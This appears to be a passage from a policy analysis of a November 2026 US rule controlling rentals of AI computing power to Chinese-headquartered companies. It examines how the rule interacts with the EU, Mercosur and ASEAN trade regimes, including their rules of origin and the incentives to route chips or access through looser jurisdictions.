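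| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for controlling frontier training. Hardware with 12,000,000 TPP has a theoretical maximum of 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> eight-bit operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, it would need more than two years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control weights, so a customer just above the threshold could not train a leading model quickly. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which can require much less computing power than training them.

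The threshold covers access at a single data centre or across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing 800 H100s between two networked buildings. However, a Chinese developer might stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It would struggle to use them together for a single training run, but it could run separate copies of a finished model on them.

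It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of access for covered "companies", and Katten in terms of a single company. If BIS adds customers' chips together, ten unrelated Chinese firms renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit.

### Who counts as the customer

Section 744.24 takes the headquarters test that BIS already used for companies buying chips and applies it to companies that rent computing power. For example, a Thai subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as a covered customer even if it rents chips in Bangkok and all its staff are Thai.

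The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage in the preamble about data centres whose customer is from outside the embargoed group. The control can still apply if that customer trains models for a company from an embargoed country or provides models to one. If a French developer rents a large cluster in Germany and supplies its model to a Chinese carmaker, the data centre's chip supplier may need a licence, even if the carmaker has never had an account there. The United States could therefore affect a foreign company's sales of its own models, even after repealing its control on model weights.

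A headquarters test is fairly easy to apply, but companies can move their headquarters. A Chinese group might turn its foreign business into a separate company based in Singapore. To prevent this, BIS expects suppliers to find out whether any of a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly under the "ownership or control" of persons in Macau or an embargoed country. Holland & Knight thinks this expands the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Lawyers may still disagree about whether a Singaporean company with a controlling Chinese shareholder is itself covered, or whether the shareholder is only a reason to investigate further.

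Chip suppliers therefore have to check their customers' customers. A company selling servers to a data centre in Spain must obtain information about the operator's own customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. If the operator does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Without this presumption, an operator could protect its suppliers by keeping its customer list secret.

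### Licences for five countries

A separate rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS chose these countries because it believes chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

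The supplier needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but it must send BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, their parents, the products, their TPP and the quantities. The supplier can therefore ship chips to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to ship the same chips to a Malaysian competitor.

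This advantage applies only to the purchase. Section 744.24 has no exemption for data centres run by American companies, so both competitors need a licence to receive chips at a site that will rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. The exclusion may also be temporary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent remarks by the president about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, but it is unclear whether they will become policy.

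Holland & Knight reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS does not list the Emirates in its summary of countries newly subject to licensing, so companies shipping there would need to check the full regulations.

### From ranking countries to following customers

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes BIS as now "following the compute". Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish operator without special approval had to compete for a share of Poland's quota, even if all its customers were Polish hospitals. It can now import any number of chips, but its supplier needs a licence if the operator plans to rent many of them to Chinese companies.

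| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The group to which a country belonged | Where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Limits on quantity | National caps for the middle group | No national caps; a licence above 12,000,000 TPP for covered customers |
| Approved data-centre operators | Received larger allowances | Approval scheme removed |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Limited indirectly, through controls on models | Directly controlled above the threshold |
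| Closed model weights | Controlled above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | No specific classification |

National caps restricted many harmless users, but officials could enforce them by counting shipments, without knowing what happened inside each data centre. A customer test affects fewer harmless users, but it works only if operators know who their customers are and tell the truth about them.

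The change is also incomplete, because the five-country requirement still depends on destination. The customer test classifies companies by their parent's country and omits many other possible signs of danger, such as the kind of work a customer does. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory face the same licence requirement, although BIS can distinguish between them when it decides their suppliers' applications.

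### A data centre in an allied state

The rule can bind an operator long after it has received its chips. Suppose a German company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025. In March 2027 it starts renting 800 of them, about 12.7 million TPP, to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group. The chips stay in Frankfurt, and no American company takes part in the deal. BIS still treats the new use as a transfer within Germany, for which the operator needs an American licence, even if another company originally imported the chips.

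The United States bases its jurisdiction on the hardware, so covered chips remain subject to its export rules wherever they go, even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server. These rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small amount of American content, but a company cannot use this exemption if it knows of a use that section 744.24 restricts. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Robson, 2025) warned that American controls apply to GPUs "in perpetuity". Robson was writing for operators that only house their tenants' servers, many of which may have assumed that export law did not concern them.

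American officials cannot switch off chips in a German data centre, so their main leverage is that the operator will probably want to buy more. The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse future licences or put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. It also warns that it may act against countries that "tolerate evasion", for example by restricting imports from them or giving them a lower status under US export controls. A host government could therefore face American penalties because its law permits a rental that the US government wants to prevent.

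Private companies will do much of the daily enforcement. Katten advises operators to prohibit resale to restricted customers in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. It suggests that lenders make breaches of export law a ground for default. A German operator may then have to follow the American rule under its loan agreement, even if a German court would reject US jurisdiction.

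### Whether the statute allows it

Lawyers disagree about whether the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS enough authority for all of these controls. The Act lets the agency regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and renting out a chip does not clearly involve any of these. BIS previously advised that it did not. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to opinions from 2009 and 2014.

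BIS has the strongest case for requiring a licence when a supplier is about to ship new chips. It has long required licences for exports based on how the recipient plans to use them, and renting the chips to Chinese companies is one such use. The agency can argue that it is regulating the shipment, not the rental service.

That argument is harder to make about chips already in place. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes giving an item a new end use in the same foreign country, even if the item does not change hands. But cloud companies gain and lose customers all the time, and it is a stretch to describe each large new contract as a transfer of hardware. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming authority over services provided by companies outside the United States.

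BIS has the weakest case against services that began before the rule. Under section 744.24(b)(3), a data centre that was already providing this much computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Such an operator might not be importing anything or changing how it uses its chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threatened consequence also suggests a weak case, since BIS warns of restrictions on future exports where one might expect a penalty for breaking the law.

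Since October 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another covered country. BIS now maintains that this requirement always included cases in which such a company remotely used more than half of a data centre's total computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

The old provision and the new one cover different arrangements. A data centre that rents all of its 400 H100s to one Chinese company fails the old provision's 50 per cent test, even though it stays below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to the same company, it passes the old test but exceeds the new threshold.

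Morrison Foerster calls these claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and there are good reasons to doubt them. Companies could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The May 2025 warning also focused on military and intelligence uses. BIS would have had little reason to focus on those uses if it believed that most large rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal, although a transaction can breach two rules at once.

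The Remote Access Security Act raises the same doubt about this rule as it did about the Anthropic letter. BIS had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The agency could reply that the bill covers a foreign user's act of connecting to a chip, while the rule puts the duty on whoever supplies or holds the hardware. That distinction is reasonable for new shipments, but it is a much weaker justification for requiring existing services to obtain a licence.

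### The first weeks

The 90-day period ends on 17 February 2027, about four weeks after comments close on 19 January. Operators may therefore have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will revise the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, still described the rule in its original form on 3 December.

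Malaysia's government has promised to comply, but it does not yet have the information the rule depends on. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani had asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once he received official notice of the requirements. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that his ministry had no details of operators' customers in China. Malaysian law had never required operators to disclose these details, and most operators had signed confidentiality agreements.

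Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this is a particular problem for colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling for their tenants' servers. These operators may not be able to see who ultimately uses the chips, so even an honest one could lose its supply of American hardware because it cannot answer its supplier's questions.

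## Customs unions: one external rule, free movement inside

When a container of bicycles from Taiwan lands at Rotterdam, Dutch customs officers charge the EU's tariff, because the Netherlands has none of its own. The bicycles are then in free circulation, so a dealer can truck them to Warsaw without paying duty again or proving where they came from. Free circulation depends on the common tariff. If Poland charged less than the Netherlands, importers would land their goods at Gdańsk instead, and the Dutch would have to put customs officers back on their land border to collect their higher rate.

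When a Polish dealer's bicycles enter the EU through the Netherlands, Dutch customs collects the duty. Members of a customs union therefore need a rule for dividing revenue. They also need a way to set their common tariff. In the EU, the Council sets it on a proposal from the Commission. Members pass 75 per cent of the duties they collect to the EU budget and keep the rest to cover the cost of collection. The Southern African Customs Union has weaker institutions. In practice, South Africa sets most of the tariff, and the members pool their customs duties and divide them according to how much each imports from the others.

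### What would correspond in AI access

| Part of a customs union | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| One external tariff | One rule on which outsiders may obtain the members' models, weights, chips or computing time |
| Free circulation after entry | A chip or a copy of the weights that one member has admitted may move to any other, and a customer one member has approved may buy from suppliers in all of them |
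| A common authority or a revenue rule | A joint licensing body, or an agreed way to divide a limited supply of chips |

Tariffs apply mainly to imports, while access regimes apply mainly to technology exports, so the first row describes a union of suppliers. Most states buy their frontier models and chips from abroad. A common rule among buyers would have to cover other things, such as the security standards they promise the supplier's government and the foreign customers they agree not to serve.

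An importer can bring goods in by paying a tariff, but a company that fails to get a licence cannot pay for access instead. Members therefore face a different risk when they trust one another's officials to issue licences. If customs officers in one country undercharge, the EU can recover the money, as it did from the United Kingdom after British customs let in undervalued Chinese clothing and shoes for years. If a licensing officer approves the wrong recipient for model weights, every member is exposed to the consequences and none can undo the transfer.

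Free circulation of goods does little to help a customer who uses a model over a network, because nothing passes through customs. In the EU, the freedom to provide services covers this kind of access. A French developer can sell a Polish hospital access to its model without the Polish government's permission, subject to EU-wide rules.

### Trade policy or national security

The EU treaties provide grounds for both EU and national control over exports of sensitive technology. Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) includes export policy in the common commercial policy, an area of exclusive EU competence where members may legislate only if the EU empowers them to. But Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 TFEU also lets a member take the measures it considers necessary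 to protect its essential security interests in connection with the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material.

The Court of Justice dealt with this conflict on 17 October 1995 in two German cases about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In *Werner*, the authorities had refused a manufacturer a licence to sell an industrial furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, prosecutors had charged three men with supplying plant and chemicals to Iraq in the 1980s without the required licences.

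The Court held that a restriction on exports is trade policy even if the government's reason for it is foreign policy or security. Otherwise, a member could remove a measure from EU control just by giving it a security purpose. Germany could still require licences, but only because the EU's own regulation on exports let members restrict them on grounds of public security. The Court read public security to include a state's external security, because a serious disturbance in foreign relations can endanger people at home. In *Leifer* the Court added that national authorities have some discretion, and that in certain circumstances they may make an applicant prove that the goods are for civilian use.

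In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of communications data, the Court held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. This weakens the argument that the earlier judgments would come out differently now because Article 4(2) took its present form after them, in 2009. Article 346 fits commercial chips and models poorly, since it concerns military products and forbids members to distort competition in other products. A government could invoke it much more easily for a targeting system built for an army than for a general-purpose model that an army also uses.

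On this reading, the EU could take over the licensing of AI exports if its legislators agreed. It came close to doing this for COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021, when the Commission responded to a shortage by requiring authorisation for exports. Manufacturers applied to national authorities, which had to follow the Commission's opinion. That March, Italy blocked the export of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia with the Commission's agreement. But the scheme was temporary, and governments guard their intelligence about foreign buyers more closely than information about vaccine orders, so this precedent is better evidence of the EU's legal powers than of what members would accept.

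### A common list with national licences

Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, is the EU's main law on exports of sensitive civilian technology. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence to leave the EU, and the list applies directly in every member state. A company applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, such as the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control in Germany. The licence is valid throughout the EU, so a German exporter can ship from Antwerp. This is a form of mutual recognition, in which one state treats another's licence as equivalent to its own.

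National authorities still make the decision. Each weighs its own country's foreign and security policy and the risk that the buyer will divert the item. It must check whether another member has refused an essentially identical transaction, and consult that member if so. It can still approve the export if it explains its decision to the other members and the Commission. The one true exception is the Regulation's general authorisations, which permit certain low-risk exports from anywhere in the EU, including exports of most listed items to the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

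Article 9 also lets members control items outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Netherlands cited Article 9 in June 2023 when it extended its licence requirements to more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The EU had no power to impose that control. The Dutch government had announced its plans in March, but enforcement began only in September. Japan's parallel controls also took months. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. According to Financial Times figures that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

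Exporters can avoid a national list by sending items through another member state, and Article 10 only partly prevents this. Annex I has no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, so suppose France put them on its own list. A French developer would then need a French licence to send the weights to India, but could still send them to a Spanish company, since transfers between members generally need a licence only for the most sensitive items. If the developer knew that the Spanish company would pass the weights on to India, France could require a licence for the first transfer too. But if the Spanish company decided to export them later, France would have no control over that export. Article 10 lets Spain enforce a requirement based on the French list, but only if the Spanish authority knows about the sale and has told the exporter that the weights may be intended for a use of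 concern.

Several members, including Spain and France, followed the Dutch with national lists covering quantum computers and some chip technology. The Commission then brought much of this into Annex I. Its September 2025 update, in force since 15 November, added quantum computers, more chipmaking and testing equipment, and "advanced computing integrated circuits" and related assemblies. Russia's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement had blocked agreement on such items there, so the Commission relied on commitments that EU members had made without Russia. The update brought the national lists closer together but did not change who grants licences, so two members can still reach different decisions about the same chip and buyer.

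The Regulation also lacks some of the tools the United States uses. CSIS reports that the EU and its members have no equivalent of the American Entity List and have to use sanctions to restrict a particular company. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government. No US ally has a meaningful equivalent to the American claim of control over chips made abroad with American technology. Remote access is another gap. The Regulation treats making listed software available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export, but that definition is harder to apply to a customer who only sends questions to a model or runs a program on rented chips.

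### How the Diffusion Rule divided the EU

The United States sorted EU members into two groups in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, even though they belong to the same customs union. Ten were in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (TRT World, 2025). The other seventeen were in the middle tier: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all thirteen countries that had joined the EU since 2004 (European Parliament, *US export controls of AI chips*, 2025).

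The top tier's advantage came from a licence exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A data centre could obtain chips under the exception only if both it and its owner's headquarters were in top-tier countries. For closed model weights, only the headquarters had to be in a top-tier country, as long as the weights went to a secure facility outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

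| Company and data centre | Chips under the top-tier exception | Closed weights under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| German company, data centre in Germany | Yes | Yes, if secure |
| German company, data centre in Poland | No | Yes, if secure |
| Polish company, data centre in Germany | No | No |
| Polish company, data centre in Poland | No | No |

A company that could not use the exception had to rely on its country's quota, the allowance for small orders, special approval or an individual licence. The third row conflicts most directly with EU law, which gives a Polish company the same right as a German one to set up in Germany.

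The rule also restricted what buyers could do with the chips after delivery. Before receiving chips under the exception, a top-tier buyer had to certify that it would not pass them to any company located or headquartered outside the tier without American permission. A server in free circulation in the EU could cross from Frankfurt to Poznań without German or Polish formalities, but its owner would have needed American approval to sell it to a company there. The buyer also had to promise not to rent out the chips to companies from outside the tier for training models above the rule's threshold. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. The EU and its members jointly fund several of these machines, which are open to users from across the Union. Under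 the rule, a Polish developer might have been unable to train its largest model on a machine in Finland that Polish taxpayers had helped to buy.

*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that each middle-group country could import about 50,000 high-performance chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed a security agreement with Washington. Poland had about 5,000 installed. PISM calls the short-term consequences minor, a judgement that carries some weight because Poland had reason to complain. It was more worried about investment and about later years, when 50,000 chips would not be enough to build a leading model. Companies from the top tier could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing capacity in the middle group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of its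 countries. A French cloud company would therefore face these limits if it expanded in Warsaw, but not in Frankfurt.

The Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, and Šefčovič, who is responsible for trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that it was in America's economic and security interest for the EU to buy advanced chips without limits. They did not claim that the United States had broken a legal duty to treat the members alike. Members of the European Parliament were more forceful about the effects within the EU, saying in a question to the Commission that the tiers challenged the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI.

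According to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*, Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior Commission trade official, told MEPs in February 2025 that the Commission had asked Washington to explain its choice and received no answer. PISM reports that the official criteria were strong export controls and agreement with American security and foreign policy. All 27 members apply the same Dual-Use Regulation, so the common list cannot explain why Washington treated them differently. Differences in how well national authorities enforce it might, which would mean that leaving licences to the members gave an outside government a reason to distinguish between them. But if enforcement was the test, it is odd that the division followed the date of accession so closely.

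The split also gave the disadvantaged members a reason to bargain separately. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that if President Trump kept the rule, he should move Poland and the Baltic states to the top tier. That would have rewarded four of the seventeen and left the other thirteen with fewer allies. The Commission tried to prevent separate bargaining. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025), in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips*, reported that the Commission was collecting comments for a single response and had asked to be told about any bilateral contacts. PISM suggested a middle course, with the excluded members lobbying together.

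No one can tell whether the common response would have held, because the new administration dropped the rule in May 2025 for its own reasons. The Atlantic Council has called the episode probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI.

The EU had more success as a single negotiator that summer, when chips became part of a wider trade deal. Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, reported that the joint statement of August 2025 covered $40 billion of American AI chips for the whole EU, along with security standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The Commission could negotiate for all 27 member states because trade is an EU power. But keeping the promise about leakage depends largely on national licensing authorities that the Commission does not control.

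### Brazil and the other members of Mercosur

The November 2026 rule divided a second customs union, Mercosur. Its members are Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay, Uruguay, Bolivia, which became a full member in 2024, and Venezuela, which has been suspended since 2016. Of these countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security named only Brazil, the largest economy, among the five new destinations for which advanced chips need a licence.

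The rules for the other members depend on older American country lists. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the destinations those requirements covered in October 2023. They included Venezuela, for which applications were likely to fail, but not Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay or Uruguay. Unless the United States has since moved one of those four to another group, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to São Paulo but not to Montevideo. It would still need one for Montevideo if it knew that the data centre there would rent enough of the chips to Chinese companies.

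Brazilian companies are most concerned about competition at home, where American-owned rivals can receive chips without a licence. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) cites a warning from ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, that this may make competition unequal. The Brazilian government has set up a task force to measure the effect.

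Free circulation gives Brazilian buyers little help, partly because Mercosur has never completed it. The common external tariff has many exceptions, including computing equipment, on which members may charge different rates. Brazil can charge duty on a server even if duty was already paid in Uruguay, because a 2004 agreement to end such double charging has taken effect only for some goods. Mercosur members therefore still ask for proof of origin when they trade with one another, which a complete customs union would not need.

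Even a complete customs union would leave the American rule in place. Moving a server from Montevideo to São Paulo is a re-export under US law, and the seller needs a licence unless the recipient qualifies as American. Mercosur law does not oblige Uruguay to check for that licence. But the US government could add Uruguay to the list or penalise it for tolerating evasion, so Uruguay's supply of chips may depend on how closely it watches trade with Brazil. The safest course for a small member would be to inspect shipments of servers to its larger neighbour, which would restore the internal border checks that a customs union is meant to remove.

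Brazilian companies have an easier option than smuggling. The licence requirement for Brazil depends on where the chips are going, not on the buyer's nationality, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary. A Brazilian cloud company could build a data centre in Paraguay, where hydroelectric power is cheap and plentiful, and serve customers in São Paulo over the network. It would appear to need no licence, provided it did not rent too much of the capacity to Chinese companies. Brazil would keep access to computing power but lose the investment, and Paraguayan courts and police would have authority over the machines. The United States could close this route by adding Paraguay to its list.

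### Binding members and binding suppliers

EU law strongly protects members from one another's export restrictions. Article 35 TFEU prohibits such restrictions between members, except for public security and a few other reasons. If a French company built a leading frontier model, France could not ordinarily reserve it for French customers.

Luxembourg used the security exception against technology in transit when it seized an American-made machine for producing memory circuits as it travelled from France to the Soviet Union. In *Richardt* (1991), the Court of Justice accepted that Luxembourg could require its own authorisation even though the goods were travelling under EU transit rules, but warned that confiscation might be disproportionate. In March 2020, France and Germany also imposed national restrictions on exports of masks and other protective equipment, including exports to other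 members. The Commission responded by requiring licences for exports from the EU, and the national restrictions on trade within the EU soon ended.

None of these rules binds the US government, which is not a party to either EU treaty. EU law can, however, bind American companies that sell in Europe. Since 2018 the Geo-blocking Regulation has barred traders from refusing many online services to final customers because of their nationality or place of residence within the EU. If the US government allowed an American developer to serve Germans but not Poles, the developer could face a US order to discriminate and an EU rule forbidding it. It could comply with both by withdrawing from the whole EU, much as Anthropic shut out its American customers when it could not separate them from foreigners. German users would then lose the model, and Polish users would still not have it.

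The EU could also forbid its own companies to comply with American chip controls. Its Blocking Statute of 1996 prohibits them from complying with certain American sanctions, such as those on Cuba, and the Commission can add other foreign laws to the list. But a Frankfurt data centre that ignored an American licence requirement to obey the statute would risk its future supply of chips, because the EU can penalise the data centre for complying with American rules but cannot use the statute to make Nvidia supply it.

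Export rules can also divide a union almost by accident. The list of arms-embargoed countries that Mondaq reproduced in 2023 included Cyprus, an EU member, although chips did not need a licence to go there. The November 2026 rule defines restricted customers partly by whether they are headquartered in a country on that list. If Cyprus is still on the list and the rule makes no exception, a data centre in Berlin could rent freely to a company based in Athens but would have to count one based in Nicosia towards the threshold for a licence.

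Retaliation is a union's remaining way to influence an outside supplier. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure with trade restrictions. In February 2025, during the dispute over American tariffs, Rubinacci said it was too early to say whether the Commission would use the instrument. The most valuable thing Europe could withhold is probably the lithography equipment that only ASML can make. Under the arrangements described above, the Dutch government licenses its export, so the Commission could make a credible threat to withhold it only with Dutch agreement.

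## Free-trade areas: separate external rules and tests of origin

Singapore charges customs duty on almost no goods, while Thailand charges it on thousands of products. Both belong to the free-trade area of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose eleven members have removed most tariffs on one another's goods but have no common external tariff. Without rules of origin, importers would avoid Thailand's duties by shipping goods from outside ASEAN through Singapore, so Thailand would in effect have Singapore's tariff.

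Under the ASEAN Trade in Goods Agreement, a product with foreign parts generally qualifies for duty-free treatment if at least 40 per cent of its value comes from within the area, or if the manufacturing puts it in a different tariff category from its parts. A fan that leaves a Malaysian factory at $100 and contains $55 of Chinese parts has 45 per cent regional content, so it can enter Thailand duty-free. Thailand charges its ordinary tariff on a finished Chinese fan that has only passed through a Malaysian warehouse.

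### When a detour pays

Importers deflect goods through the member with the lower barrier when:

barrier in the stricter member − barrier in the looser member > cost of the detour

Suppose a machine from outside a free-trade area costs $10,000, its destination within the area charges a 20 per cent tariff, and a neighbouring member charges 5 per cent. Without rules of origin, the importer pays $2,000 in duty by shipping directly or $500 by shipping through the neighbour. The detour saves $1,500 in duty, so it is worthwhile if the extra freight and handling cost $400. If the neighbour charged 17 per cent, the detour would save only $300, and the importer would ship directly. A rule of origin removes the saving because the importer must pay the destination's 20 per cent tariff by either route.

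The same formula applies to export licences if the barrier is measured as the premium a refused buyer would pay to get around the refusal. Suppose a buyer who cannot get a licence for a $300,000 server would pay a smuggler $400,000 for one. A dealer in a neighbouring country that requires no licence can buy the server at the normal price. He spends $20,000 on freight and false papers and runs a 10 per cent risk that customs officers seize the server before he is paid $400,000, an average loss of $40,000. His costs therefore total $60,000, less than the $100,000 premium. The detour is no longer profitable once the risk of seizure reaches 20 per cent, so customs officers can deter this dealer by seizing one in five of his shipments.

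When a model is available over a network, getting access through a country with looser rules costs almost nothing. Suppose a company in a strict country would spend $2,000 on legal fees and paperwork to get approval to use a model, while a neighbouring country requires only a sign-up form. The company can open an account through a reseller in the neighbouring country for an extra $10 a month. The longer connection adds a fraction of a second to each answer, and customs officers have nothing to seize. Even a small difference between the two countries' rules is then enough to make customers use the reseller. The company's main risk is that the provider notices and closes the account.

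Renting computing power on a large scale is harder to hide, because a customer that wants a thousand chips has to find an operator with that much spare capacity, sign a substantial contract and move its data there. Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies could apparently rent lawfully. National Law Review points out that this left little reason to smuggle chips. By closing that route, the new US rule may also raise the price that some buyers will pay for smuggled chips.

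### Five tests of who belongs

A group of states that gave its own members easier access to AI would need something like a rule of origin. At least five such rules are possible, and each would classify customers differently.

| Test | A case it catches | A case it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the server | A shipment of chips to a data centre in a restricted country | A developer in that country who rents the same chips abroad | Low at delivery, higher later because owners can move servers |
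| Place of incorporation | A Shanghai company that opens an account in its own name | The same company's subsidiary, registered in Singapore | Very low: a search of the company register |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | The Singapore subsidiary | An independent Singaporean firm that rents chips for the Shanghai company | Moderate: ownership records from several countries, which go out of date |
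| Nationality of the user | A restricted country's citizen who uses a permitted company's account | A Dutch engineer who runs the Shanghai company's programs | High: identity documents for every person behind every account |
| Final use | A Malaysian company that openly trains a model for a foreign army | The same company, if it describes the work as medical research | Highest: inspecting the work itself, or trusting the customer's description |

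The results also depend on whom the officials test. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The data centre belonged to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore.

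If the report is right, the arrangement would have looked entirely Southeast Asian to anyone who checked only Speedmatrix. The servers were in Malaysia, the company was Malaysian and its parent was Singaporean. The result of the parent test changes only if the test also covers Alibaba, the end customer. A nationality test would require the names of the people who used the chips, many of whom might never have visited Malaysia. The result of a final-use test could change from day to day. For example, under the November rule's exclusion for recommender systems, Alibaba could use the chips to suggest products to shoppers, but not to train a language model.

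Nvidia applies its own, simpler test. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, the company requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. That keeps them just below the 50 per cent test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) older restriction, but not necessarily below the new threshold. Within Nvidia's limit, a partner with 10,000 H100 chips could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which a licence is needed.

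Officials can also use physical signs, such as a data centre's electricity supply. BIS advised exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Officials can easily check for a large electricity supply, but they can't tell from it who is using the computers, and an ordinary cloud provider may need as much power as an AI developer.

### ASEAN's members under American rules

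The November rule left ASEAN's members in four positions. The table combines the rule with the older American country lists, on the assumption that the United States has not moved any other members since the changes described below.

| ASEAN members | US licence for advanced chips, based on destination |
|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | New requirement, unless the recipient has a US parent or headquarters |
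| Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam | Required under older rules, with a presumption of approval |
| Myanmar | Required under older rules, with a presumption of denial |
| Brunei, the Philippines, Timor-Leste | Not required |

The older requirements were also a response to deflection. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS extended its chip licensing to 43 countries in October 2023 because it feared that Chinese buyers were using some of them as transshipment points. Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 43. The United States has now added them, which makes the Philippines a more attractive place for the next warehouse or data centre.

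A&amp;O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS will presume approval for countries in its group D:1, which includes Vietnam. Malaysian applications depend partly on how BIS rates Malaysia's own controls, so a Vietnamese buyer could have an easier application than a Malaysian one, even though Vietnam has been on the American lists for longer and is supposedly the greater concern.

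Countries can also negotiate better access. Cambodia left the list of arms-embargoed countries in February 2026, after reaching a trade agreement with the United States, but remained in D:1, according to Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026). Exporters still need a licence to send chips there, but BIS now presumes approval rather than denial. Cambodian companies no longer count as restricted customers when they rent chips in other countries.

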